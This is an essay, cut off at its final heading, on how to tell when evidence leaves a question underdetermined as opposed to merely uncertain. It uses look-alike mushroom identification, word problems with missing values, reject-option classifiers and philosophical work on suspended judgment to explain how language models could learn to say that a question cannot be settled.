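# Teaching AI Models to Say That the Evidence Does Not Settle a Question

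## What it means for evidence to leave a question open

A question is underdetermined when the available evidence leaves more than one answer open, even to a fully competent reader. Someone who points this out gives a "cannot be determined" verdict. The verdict is a claim about the evidence, so it can be right or wrong, and a person can be quite sure of it. Mycologists, radiologists and forensic examiners give such verdicts as part of their ordinary work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also asked underdetermined questions. Researchers are still working out how well they recognize these questions and what training would make the models say that the evidence does not settle the answer.

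A beginner and a specialist may both decline to name a small brown mushroom on a lawn from a photograph taken from above. The beginner doesn't know the possible species, while the specialist knows several and knows that the photograph doesn't show the features that distinguish them. One candidate is the lawnmower's mushroom, a common species that young children often nibble. Two other candidates, the toxic species *Galerina marginata* and *Conocybe filaris*, have somewhat smaller spores, mostly 7.5 to 10.5 thousandths of a millimeter long, according to the Beaty Biodiversity Museum's *Panaeolina foenisecii*. The spore walls are smooth in the *Conocybe* and slightly rough in the other two species. An ordinary snapshot shows none of these differences. Photographs alone are sometimes not enough to identify a mushroom, according to a guide on iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings.

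The difference matters to anyone thinking of eating the mushroom. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Little Brown Mushrooms* explains that many little brown mushrooms are harmless but a few are deadly, and that *Galerina* is probably the most dangerous. The Beaty Biodiversity Museum's *Galerina marginata* opens with a warning that this species resembles the psilocybin mushrooms some people look for, and that both can grow on wood chips.

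### The strict definition

In the strict sense, a question is underdetermined if two complete situations both fit the evidence and background knowledge but give different answers.

*U-Space* (2026), a study of how uncertainty arises in language models, includes a word problem with one number missing. Five consignees split a shipping bill made up of 320 pounds for freight, 145 pounds for duty, and an unrecorded handling fee. The task is to find how much each pays. Assuming an equal split, a handling fee of 35 pounds would bring the total to 500 pounds, so each would pay 100. A fee of 85 pounds would bring the total to 550, so each would pay 110. Both fees are consistent with the problem, so the question is underdetermined. The study also includes an answerable version that gives the handling fee as 85 pounds, which makes 110 pounds the only answer.

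Some questions about the incomplete problem can still be answered. Each share is 93 + h/5 pounds, where h is the handling fee, so unless the fee is negative, we know that each consignee pays more than 90 pounds, even though we don't know the exact share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* has a similar case, in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this cannot say how many oranges the shopper bought, but can say that it was not six. The observer can also say that the number of apples is even, since it equals 10 minus twice the number of oranges. Underdetermination is therefore a property of a question and the evidence together, not of the evidence alone.

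Machine-learning researchers have expressed the same idea in several notations. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, collect all the answers that the context supports into a set, and count a question as answerable only if the set has exactly one member. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, treat a problem as a list of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known and a target variable. A problem is underspecified if nobody can derive the target from the rest. Their formulation also identifies what to ask for, which is the smallest set of variables whose values would fix the target. In the shipment problem, that set contains only h. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, define a missing-premise problem as one that looks well posed but lacks at least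 one premise needed for a unique answer. The shipment problem fits this definition, and a good reply to it can ask for the handling fee, give the formula 93 + h/5, or decline to name a figure.

### Why empirical questions need a graded definition

The strict version is too demanding for identifying a mushroom found in the woods. Suppose the specialist now has the mushroom itself, a slide of its spores and a DNA sequence. This evidence is still consistent with a prankster having swapped the slide and contaminated the sample. Descartes' Evil Demon is the extreme case of such a story, since our experiences would be just the same if the demon caused them all. If one rival story is enough to leave a question open, then every empirical question is open, and calling a question open no longer distinguishes cases where we have only a bad photograph from cases where we have a well-examined specimen.

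Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, made the general form of this complaint against philosophers of science. He accepted that indefinitely many incompatible theories each entail any finite body of evidence, but he denied that much follows from this. The result concerns only deductive logic and leaves open whether the rival theories are equally reasonable to believe. He thought the mistake was to suppose that "the logically possible and the reasonable are coextensive."

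A defender of the strict version could reply that "nobody swapped the slide" is part of the background knowledge, which would rule out a swap. This reply works for word problems, because by convention the stated numbers are true. With a real specimen, background knowledge only makes a swap very unlikely. Somebody then has to decide how unlikely a swap must be before it can be ruled out, which is a matter of degree.

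Let M\*(E) be the highest probability that a fully competent reader could justifiably give to any answer on evidence E. A fully competent reader has the relevant background knowledge and applies it without mistakes. Let τ be the standard of proof, the probability that an answer must reach before anyone should assert it. The question is underdetermined at standard τ if M\*(E) is below τ.

In an invented example, a specialist who has only the photograph might justifiably give a probability of 0.70 to the lawnmower's mushroom, 0.20 to a *Conocybe* and 0.10 to everything else. Then M\*(E) is 0.70. For a caption in a nature diary, τ might be 0.6, so the photograph is good enough. For someone who means to eat the mushroom, τ might be 0.999, so the question is still open. Setting τ to 1 gives something close to the strict version, since only an answer that holds in every situation that is still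 possible can reach it.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the threshold to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier, a program that assigns labels, declines to answer whenever the probability of its most likely label is below a set threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, then answering with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better when p is above 1 − c. When a mistake is a thousand times worse than declining, the threshold τ is 0.999. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out, a high threshold reduces errors among the answers but leaves more cases unanswered.

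Unlike M\*(E), the probability in Chow's rule is the classifier's own estimate, and a poor classifier may be unsure about nearly everything. The same authors separate two reasons for declining. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier declines because an object falls in a region where the classes overlap. In novelty rejection, it declines because the object is unlike most of what it saw in training. The specialist with the photograph is closer to ambiguity rejection, and the beginner is closer to novelty rejection. Roughly, only ambiguity is a fact about the evidence, which is why an underdetermined question is not the same as low confidence.

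Nobody can measure M\*(E) directly, and two good specialists may give somewhat different estimates. Often, though, it matters only which side of the threshold τ the value falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2 in which, once the probability of a label is known to exceed 0.8, whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. Cases close to τ will stay disputable.

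### What the verdict is relative to

Under the graded definition, whether a question is open depends partly on the evidence, so a specialist who declines to name the mushroom from the photograph may name it from a spore slide. It also depends on background knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline when they should, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give her. A vet who weighed the dog that morning can answer, but a stranger would first need to know her weight. The third factor is the standard of proof, as the diary and the dinner plate showed.

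The fourth is how specific an answer the questioner wants. A photograph that cannot settle a mushroom's species may settle its genus, or at least that it is a gilled mushroom. The probability of a broad answer is the sum of the probabilities of the more specific answers inside it, so merging answers can raise M\*(E) but never lower it. Sometimes the question does not make clear how specific the answer should be. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), which sorts underspecified questions into types, has a class for undetermined perspective or granularity.

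Even so, the claim that the species cannot be determined is not a matter of opinion. It is either correct or incorrect for a given photograph, body of mycological knowledge, threshold and level of detail.

A rival approach defines the sufficiency of evidence by how often a particular model answers correctly with it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) takes this approach, observing that models often answer correctly from insufficient context. The definition has the large advantage that successes can be counted. But it would not distinguish the beginner's trouble from the specialist's, since neither can name the mushroom, and it counts lucky guesses as signs that the evidence was sufficient. The competent reader is a better standard for deciding whether "cannot be determined" is true of a photograph, though the success rate may well be more useful for deciding how far to trust one model's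 answers.

### Gaps that evidence could close, and gaps that nothing could

People know how to fill some gaps in the evidence. The shipper can look up the handling fee, and the finder of the mushroom can go back and collect it. But if a lawnmower has since shredded the mushroom and only the photograph remains, nobody can now establish what species it was. Philosophers draw a related distinction between transient underdetermination, where the evidence people currently have doesn't settle the question, and permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence could. The shredded mushroom falls between the two, because someone could once have gathered more evidence but no longer can.

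More evidence of the wrong kind can be useless. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails, and the question is what an observer would see at place 1. A single observation there would reveal the hidden coin and settle the question. But all the data so far come from place 0, where every observation is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one, so a million more observations from place 0 would leave the odds even.

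Young also works out a noisy version, in which each look at place 1 is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty remaining after k such looks is at most 0.6 to the power k nats (a fair coin flip has about 0.69 nats), so ten looks reduce it to at most about 0.006. Observations at place 0, such as fifty more photographs of the cap from above, still don't reduce it at all. The spore slide is an observation at place 1.

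Young concludes that one cannot call uncertainty reducible without saying what data someone may collect. The same applies to a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a person who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. "Nothing could settle this" is therefore a stronger claim than "this photograph does not settle it", and it needs its own support. It makes sense to stop looking if the first claim is true, and to say what evidence would help if only the second is.

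### Questions that fail for other reasons

A question can lack a good answer without being underdetermined. AbstentionBench sorts the cases where a model should abstain into six groups, three of which are easy to confuse with cases of missing evidence.

A question with a false premise differs from an underdetermined one. "Which of the two mushrooms in this picture is poisonous?" has no answer if the picture contains only one mushroom, because no situation fits the question. When a question is underdetermined, more than one situation fits. Gu and colleagues' set definition covers both failures because it includes any set that does not have exactly one member, but the right replies differ. A reply should correct a false premise, and more evidence about the mushroom would not make the question answerable.

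Ambiguous wording is harder to distinguish from underspecification. *U-Space* gives the example of a morning van that holds 40 crates and an evening van that holds 64, followed by a statement that "it" was three-quarters full. The van held 30 crates if "it" means the morning van and 48 if "it" means the evening van. Li and colleagues call this ambiguity rather than underspecification because each reading gives a solvable problem, and the difficulty arises earlier, in turning the sentence into a problem. Asking what the speaker meant resolves it. The distinction is thin, though, because what the speaker meant is also missing information, and some researchers put the two cases in one class.

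Other questions are matters of taste. Whether the mushroom is pretty depends on who is looking, and even a complete description of it would not settle the question.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then usually train it further with example replies, people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the rule rewards only answers that match the expected solution, training does little to teach the model to say that a problem is missing necessary information, such as a handling fee.

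Abstention is any response that gives no definite answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, lists three grounds for it: nobody could answer the query as posed, the model has too little confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values, for instance by compromising someone's safety. "I can't help with that" may rest on any of these grounds, whereas "cannot be determined" means only that nobody could answer the query as posed.

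A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, if it gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy should be right. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes. For a confidence score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) applied this measure to the hedges that models add to their answers unprompted, and found an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

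*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from missing or ambiguous information in the question or evidence. Model uncertainty comes from a given model's limits, on a question that does have a determinate answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues want models to tell the two apart so that they can ask the user about the first and use a search engine or calculator for the second.

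The wider literature uses these terms differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "data uncertainty" to mean inherent randomness that no further information can reduce, which would exclude the unrecorded handling fee. The older terms, aleatoric for irreducible uncertainty and epistemic for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, are also ambiguous. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the probability of some event to either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. They add that in a conversation, apparently irreducible uncertainty can become reducible as soon as the model asks a question. Ren and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by where the shortfall lies, and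 both can occur together, as when the mushroom photograph does not show the spores and the beginner could not have interpreted them anyway.

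## Why an underdetermined question differs from low confidence

M\*(E), the highest probability that a fully competent reader could justifiably give to any answer, depends on the evidence and not on who is reading it. A reader's own confidence is the probability they give to the answer they would choose. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, so there are four combinations. The examples in the table all concern a little brown mushroom that somebody may want to eat, so the standard of proof τ is high.

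| | The reader is confident | The reader is not confident |
|---|---|---|
| M\*(E) is high | A specialist with the specimen and a spore slide names the species. | A beginner looks at the same slide and cannot interpret it. |
| M\*(E) is low | A forager glances at a photograph of the cap and is sure it shows the harmless lawnmower's mushroom. | A specialist looks at the same photograph and declines to name a species. |

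A beginner with a slide of a mushroom's spores and a specialist with only a photograph of the mushroom might both give a 0.7 probability that it is a lawnmower's mushroom. That number alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, which need different remedies. The beginner should show the slide to someone else, while the specialist needs spores because a second opinion on the photograph won't help. Researchers have to measure whether language models have separate internal signals for these two cases.

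The forager is the dangerous case because people can't tell from the forager's manner that the answer may be wrong. If the forager is 95% confident where a competent reader would be 70% confident, then over a hundred such photographs the forager will expect five mistakes and make about thirty. Chow's rule, applied to the forager's own confidence, would accept most of these answers at any ordinary threshold. Even a correct answer wouldn't justify the forager's confidence, because the photograph would have looked much the same if the mushroom had been a *Galerina*. SuffiCE, which trains a model's confidence to follow its evidence, is relevant to this kind of error.

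The table doesn't show whether the answer is correct, so a beginner who confidently misreads the slide belongs in the same cell as the specialist who reads it correctly.

### Being sure that the question is open

The specialist with the photograph is 70% confident that this is the lawnmower's mushroom, and might be 99% confident that no competent reader could name the species from this photograph to a standard of 99.9% confidence. These two judgments are consistent because they concern different claims, just as someone can be certain that a coin is fair and have no idea how it will land.

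We can be even more certain that a word problem is underdetermined. Handling fees of 35 and 85 pounds both fit the incomplete shipping bill but give different shares, which anyone can check with arithmetic. The verdict about the photograph is easier to get wrong because it depends on knowing which features separate the species and what the picture shows. A distinguishing feature at the edge of the frame would refute it. These verdicts can therefore be well or poorly calibrated themselves. If a specialist judges a hundred photographs insufficient to identify the species, with 99% confidence each time, about one of them should turn out to be sufficient.

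### Suspending judgment

Philosophers have mostly studied this as a question about a person's state of mind. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, not just the lack of a belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. Thinking about a question without forming a belief isn't enough either. Friedman imagines two readers wondering whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury at a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that there is nothing to go on and suspends judgment. The other starts to think it through but forgets the question when a plumber arrives, and so has no belief about the jury either but hasn't suspended judgment.

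Deliberately refusing to form a view doesn't count as suspending judgment either. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any view about their eyesight to avoid thinking about them. In the terms used for language models, this person abstains without having reached any conclusion about the evidence.

The jury example also shows that suspending judgment is different from concluding that the answer cannot be determined. Women could not serve on juries in Quebec in 1970, so a reader who knew that and knew where Friedman's mother lived could rule the story out. A reader with no evidence either way was right to suspend judgment, but would have been wrong to say that nobody could know.

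On Raleigh's definition in *Suspending is Believing*, a person who suspends judgment believes that they cannot yet tell, on their evidence, whether the claim is true. Weak evidence can make that belief reasonable, as can a lack of time or expertise. Both people in the table's right-hand column may therefore suspend judgment, but only the specialist has grounds for saying that the evidence leaves the question open.

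A settled verdict is closer to the agnosticism in Wagner (2022), *Agnosticism as settled indecision*, where the agnostic is undecided and has also committed to being undecided. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, illustrates the difference with two people who ask what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read several theories online, finds none convincing and keeps looking. Agnes, a physicist, has worked on the question for decades, ruled out some of the theories and concluded that science will never establish the answer. Neither has an answer, but Agnes treats her indecision as the result of her inquiry and stops. If a skeptical old colleague were suddenly convinced by a new theory, she might go back to being merely undecided and start reading again.

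Wagner assesses the two parts separately. Being undecided is justified when no answer has enough evidence on balance. Whether to close the inquiry depends on whether more searching is worth the trouble, and a person can close it too early when the stakes are high. This distinction fits the specialist, who may have finished with the photograph and still want to know about the mushroom. Wagner's third character, a juror called Jane, also keeps her inquiry open. After hearing the first of four eyewitnesses, she leans toward a guilty verdict but commits to staying undecided until she has heard the other three.

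### Why suspension is not a middling probability

Raleigh reports Friedman's argument that a person can suspend judgment about a claim without giving it a probability near 0.5. Suppose ten photographs show unrelated mushrooms, each with an independent 0.5 probability of being poisonous. A careful person suspends judgment about each. The probability that all ten are poisonous is only 1/1024, so if suspending judgment required a probability near 0.5, the person could not suspend judgment about that claim. Friedman replies that sometimes one may. Similarly, someone whose lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning can apparently remain agnostic about whether it will win.

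The argument works against any fixed middle band of probabilities, but it is weaker against a threshold. The probability that at least one of the ten mushrooms is harmless is 1023/1024, or about 0.99902, so the question is settled if the threshold is 0.999 and open if it is 0.9999. Someone who still feels that it is open may be using a very strict threshold, as people tend to do with lotteries.

Another of Friedman's arguments is against the broader view that giving a claim any exact probability strictly between 0 and 1 counts as suspending judgment about it. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, sets it out roughly as follows. With no evidence for or against an ordinary claim, one may suspend judgment about it. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths, and since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, some of those lengths must get probability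 0 even before anyone has looked at the table. One may still suspend judgment about whether the table has one of those lengths, so suspending judgment can't always consist in giving a claim a probability above 0.

Del Rio agrees that no exact-probability account of suspension is plausible but rejects this argument. The lack of evidence doesn't require giving any particular length a probability of zero. Coherence with the person's other probabilities requires only that some lengths get zero, without determining which. "No evidence" also covers two different situations. One person holds a mystery ticket and doesn't know whether it belongs to a lottery. Another knows that her ticket is one of uncountably many, exactly one of which will win. She has no evidence favoring her ticket over the rest, but she knows a lot about the possibilities.

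### The weight of evidence and the two coins

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, from the weight of the evidence, which is how much relevant evidence there is. A new piece of relevant evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes denied that a conclusion with more weight behind it is more likely to be right, because a probability of 0.5 may be exactly what thin evidence supports. He kept the distinction in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that in the *General Theory* he explained that he did not mean "very improbable" by "very uncertain", and referred readers back to the *Treatise*'s chapter on weight.

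Keynes used urns of black and white balls as his illustration, but coins work equally well. One coin is known to be fair. The other is bent, and nobody knows which side it favors. Let θ be the bent coin's chance of landing heads, and treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.5 for both coins.

If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, the fair coin's probability of heads stays at 0.5, while the bent coin's rises to 2/3. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the bent coin's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is 0.5 again, but one more head moves it only to 502/1003, or about 0.5005. The probability is the same as at the start but much harder to shift. The philosopher James Joyce connected the weight of evidence with this kind of stability in a 2005 paper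 on how probabilities reflect evidence.

Weight still differs from underdetermination. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has about as much relevant evidence as possible, yet the next toss remains open, with M\*(E) at 0.5. Whether the coin favors heads is a separate question, and for the fair coin the answer is no. For the bent coin, the probability that it favors heads starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one head, and reaches 1023/1024 after nine heads in a row. The next toss of either coin therefore "cannot be determined", but tossing the coin a few times first is useful only if it is the bent one.

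A single probability of 0.5 may misdescribe our ignorance about the bent coin. Joyce proposed modeling such a state with imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probabilities instead of one. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses an objection by Roger White and Aron Vallinder that people who reason this way can fail to learn from evidence. Suppose the set for the bent coin includes every starting opinion, however resistant to evidence, and one of them is equivalent to having already seen the coin land tails a million times. After 999 heads in 1,000 real tosses, the probability of heads is still below 0.001 under that opinion and close to 1 under others, so the range has hardly narrowed. Excluding the most resistant opinions would solve this, but there is no evidence against them before the first toss.

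A range of probabilities doesn't capture suspension either. Friedman (2022), in *committed neutrality in the rational mind*, examines the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's theory that, roughly, a person suspends judgment when the range is wide enough. If the range runs from l to u, its width must be greater than both l and 1 − u. A range centered on 0.5 must therefore be wider than one third, so 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't qualify. An exact 0.5 has no width, so on this theory someone who knows a coin is fair, and matches their probability to the known chance, is not thereby agnostic about how it will land. Friedman thinks this is wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Width is a fair description of what is missing with the bent coin, but a question can be open even when nothing of that sort is missing.

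### The case for a single probability

A decision theorist could accept all of this and still see no use for a separate verdict. The argument has four steps:

1. A good decision depends only on how probable the possible outcomes are and how good or bad each would be.
2. A well-calibrated probability for each answer supplies the probabilities.
3. Chow's rule combines them with the costs to say whether to answer or decline.
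4. So once the probabilities and costs are known, adding "cannot be determined" changes no decision.

Thomas Albright's signal-detection critique of inconclusive findings in forensic science is a similar argument. A defender can also challenge anyone unhappy with a probability of 0.5 for the bent coin to name a better number, and nobody can.

The second step must also require the probability to make full use of the evidence, because calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 60% of the photographs in a collection show the lawnmower's mushroom, a program that answers "lawnmower's mushroom, 60%" every time is perfectly calibrated without looking at any of them. With that requirement added, the objector's argument is very strong for a single choice that somebody must make now. For example, an even-odds bet on the next toss is worth the same with either coin. Keynes himself struggled to find a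 clear example in which weight should change what a person does, and he wasn't sure the idea had much practical significance.

### What the single number leaves out

The argument looks weaker once gathering evidence is one of the choices. Suppose a player wins 60 pounds for calling the next toss correctly, and may first pay to watch a practice toss. Watching doesn't help with the fair coin. With the bent coin, a player who watches and then calls the same side will be right two times in three instead of one in two, which raises the expected winnings from 30 pounds to 40. The probability of heads was 0.5 for both coins before the practice toss, but paying to watch is worthwhile only with the bent coin, and only if it costs less than 10 pounds.

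This refutes the claim that one number is enough, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a third verdict. The objector can use a full probability model that covers both the practice toss and the real one, and calculate the 10 pounds from that. "Cannot be determined" alone is no better than 0.5 alone here, since it is true of both coins. The verdict is useful for planning only if it comes with a statement of what evidence would help.

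Stability matters when a decision depends on several events. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the bent one, because a first head from the bent coin is evidence that a second is more likely. Stability also matters to someone who will revise the number later or combine it with a colleague's observations. It makes no difference for a one-off bet. A full model already contains this information too, so this is the weakest of the replies.

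The reply that seems strongest starts from the fact that a limited reader doesn't know M\*(E). For example, a beginner who thinks two species are equally likely, and who will lose 100 pounds by naming the wrong one, has an expected loss of 50 pounds from guessing. If the beginner has a slide that settles the matter, a specialist could cut the expected loss to almost nothing, so the consultation is worth nearly 50 pounds. If the beginner has only a photograph, from which even a specialist would be right only 70% of the time, the expected loss falls to 30 pounds and the consultation is worth 20. At a fee of 30 pounds, the beginner should pay for help with the slide but not with the photograph. The beginner's own probability is 0.5 in both cases, so they can't use it to tell which case they are in.

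An objector may reply that the beginner should also estimate how well a specialist would do. That is reasonable, but it accepts that low confidence differs from an underdetermined question. The beginner now reports both a probability for the answer and a judgment about what a specialist could conclude from the evidence, and the second is a graded version of "cannot be determined". This judgment doesn't require full expertise. Someone who can't read a spore slide can still know that a cap seen from above won't separate these species. A beginner without such knowledge, though, would be guessing at the verdict, which may mislead more than the probability alone.

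The commitment to withhold judgment that Wagner describes is also useful to imperfect reasoners. A perfect reasoner could update a probability after each witness and never need to withhold judgment, but Jane has reason to fear that settling on guilt after the first witness would bias how she hears the rest.

### When the evidence favors one answer by 70 to 30

"Cannot be determined" seems a natural answer when the evidence is evenly split. It is less obvious when a photograph, read competently, favors the lawnmower's mushroom over a *Conocybe* by 70 to 30. Such evidence is informative, but M\*(E) is 0.70, so the question is open at any standard above that. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Friedman allows that a person who suspends judgment may still favor one side.

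A good report therefore says both that the photograph doesn't settle the species and that the lawnmower's mushroom is likelier, at about 70%. Someone who had to sort a hundred such photographs between the two species would get about 70 right by always choosing the likelier one, but only about 50 by guessing at random. Leaving out that the photograph doesn't settle the species is a worse omission than leaving out the probability if someone plans to eat the mushrooms.

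A beginner with a good slide might also arrive at 70 to 30 because they only half remember what the spore walls should look like. That question is not underdetermined, because a better reader could improve on 70% without any new evidence. The distinction still applies at 70 to 30, but the boundary is not sharp. Two specialists may agree about everything in the photograph and still disagree about whether it settles the question, because one requires a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.8. They should state their standard unless it is obvious.

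### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two coins illustrate the distinction machine-learning researchers commonly make between aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty. The total uncertainty about the next toss is about 0.693 nats for each coin. The epistemic part is how much learning the true chance of heads, θ, would reduce that total on average. It is zero for the fair coin. For the bent coin, an average of 0.5 nats would remain after learning θ, so the epistemic part is about 0.193 nats.

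Underdetermined questions can involve either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The fair coin's next toss is still open, and its uncertainty is aleatoric. The shipping bill includes a definite handling fee and the mushroom in the photograph belongs to a definite species, so uncertainty about them looks epistemic. The beginner's uncertainty about the slide also looks epistemic, but it is the only one of the three that studying mycology would reduce.

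Recent criticism of the split identifies a related weakness. Young proves that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data someone may collect. Someone who can toss the bent coin as often as they like can remove nearly all of the 0.193 nats, while someone who must bet at once can remove none. A "cannot be determined" verdict avoids part of this problem if it specifies the evidence it is about. For example, "This photograph does not settle the species" remains true whether or not anyone can go back to the lawn to gather more evidence.

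## How mycologists decide that a specimen cannot be named

A mycologist who says that a photograph is not enough to identify the species has usually worked by elimination. Each observation rules out some candidates, but more than one plausible species remains.

The sheathed woodtuft (*Kuehneromyces mutabilis*), a popular edible mushroom, and the deadly funeral bell (*Galerina marginata*) both grow on dead wood and look very similar. Sometimes only a microscope can separate them for certain, according to First Nature's *Kuehneromyces mutabilis (Schaeff.) Singer & A.H. Sm*. The table combines that page's description of the woodtuft with the description of the funeral bell in First Nature's *Galerina marginata (Batsch) Kühner*. A micrometer (µm) is a thousandth of a millimeter.

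| Feature | Sheathed woodtuft (edible) | Funeral bell (deadly) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Broadleaf trees, particularly birch | Conifers, sometimes broadleaf trees |
| Smell | Not distinctive | Mealy |
| Spore print | Reddish-ochre to dark cinnamon brown | Snuff brown |
| Spore size | 5.5–7.5 by 4–5 µm | 8–10 by 5–6 µm |
| Spore surface | Smooth | Covered in small warts |

### What each step can separate

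A mushroom's visible form rules out most species at once. One with pores or teeth under its cap is neither a woodtuft nor a funeral bell, since both have gills. The underside, stem and base matter as much as the cap, so *Tips for Taking Mushroom Photos for Identification* (Bowlin, Buland and Crocker) recommends photographing each and, if possible, a mushroom cut in half. Fresh woodtufts typically have a scaly stem below the ring, while the funeral bell's stem has fine lengthwise fibers. A clear side view can therefore be strong evidence, but a picture from above doesn't show the stem, and old or battered specimens may have lost their scales or ring.

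Habitat alone can't distinguish the twins. A mushroom on a birch stump is more likely to be a woodtuft, but the funeral bell sometimes grows on broadleaf wood too, and some of its close relatives prefer it. In *Phylogenetic analysis of the distribution of deadly amatoxins*, Landry, Whitton and colleagues (2021) studied *Galerina* mushrooms from western Canada, including a toxic species called *G. castaneipes*. Whenever collectors recorded the type of wood it grew on, it was rotting hardwood. The species also usually lacks a ring, so anyone who ruled out a deadly *Galerina* because a mushroom grew on hardwood and had no ring would be wrong about this one. Buried wood can also mislead collectors, because the mushrooms on it seem to grow from soil or moss, as the Beaty Biodiversity Museum points out.

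A mealy smell suggests the funeral bell, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out, since the Beaty Biodiversity Museum describes the mushroom's odor as "indistinct or like old flour." Cutting the specimen helps with other groups, because some mushrooms with pores turn blue and some with gills ooze a milky liquid.

To make a spore print, a collector leaves the cap gills-down on paper until the falling spores form a colored layer. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Deadly Galerina* describes the deadly species' print as rusty and the spores of two groups of look-alikes, the velvet foot and the honey mushrooms, as white. Psilocybin mushrooms of the genus *Psilocybe* have dark brownish or purplish spores. The print is less useful for telling the woodtuft from the funeral bell because both prints are brown.

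Under a microscope, the twins' spores differ in size and surface. These differences would decide the question, but no ordinary photograph shows them. Specialists expect to need a microscope for this genus anyway. Gulden's *Galerina* (2008) provides an identification key, a series of choices that leads to a name. The first choice concerns the shape of the cystidia, which are sterile cells on the gills, and the presence of clamps, which are small connections between fungal cells.

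The last step is usually DNA barcoding. A laboratory reads a short stretch of DNA called the internal transcribed spacer, or ITS, and compares it with reference sequences from named fungi. ITS should easily separate the woodtuft from the funeral bell, since they belong to different genera, but it is less reliable for telling close relatives apart.

### How a specialist knows that the picture falls short

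Suppose a beginner and a specialist are shown photographs, taken from above, of 100 clumps of mushrooms on birch stumps, and 95 of the clumps are woodtufts. The beginner, who knows only the woodtuft, gives every clump that name and is right 95 times. The specialist may decline to name any of them. This takes more knowledge than the beginner's guess, because the specialist has to know that the funeral bell also grows there and which features separate it from the woodtuft, and then judge that the photographs don't show them.

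Naming the species responsibly takes even more knowledge than declining to name it, because the mycologist has to rule out every other plausible species, including any they have never heard of. They can decline if there is just one plausible alternative that they can't rule out from the picture.

In Fungi Kingdom's *POISON CONTROL & the INTERNET*, a volunteer who began identifying mushrooms for New York's poison-control network in 1984 describes moving from specimens to emailed pictures. When a picture isn't enough to name a mushroom, the volunteer asks hospital staff for the missing view, such as the underside, or a vertical section if the mushroom is a small puffball. Parents may supply other evidence. On one afternoon in September 2007, three calls came in about children who had handled or eaten what turned out to be the same species, *Gyrodon merulioides*. Some of the pictures were terrible,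 but in two of the cases the family said the only tree nearby was an ash, which helped.

The volunteer's colleagues disagreed about how far to trust pictures. Dominick Laudato was very hesitant to use them, partly because images alone cannot always separate an edible species from a toxic one, such as *Lepiota rachodes* from *Chlorophyllum molybdites*. Michael Beug found pictures much better than verbal descriptions and could usually reassure callers quickly, though he too had received images without the detail he needed.

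Written guidance varies in the same way. *Wild Mushroom Safety*, from the North American Mycological Association (NAMA), states that a single photograph is never enough. In *Guidelines for Submitting Fungi and Fungi photos for Identification*, Smith tells Florida residents that he can often identify a fungus to species or genus from good photographs, and that he may request a specimen if he can't. NAMA's rule is sensible for people who may eat the mushroom, but anyone can apply it without knowing about fungi, and it doesn't assess what a particular photograph shows.

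### When the specimen and its DNA are not enough

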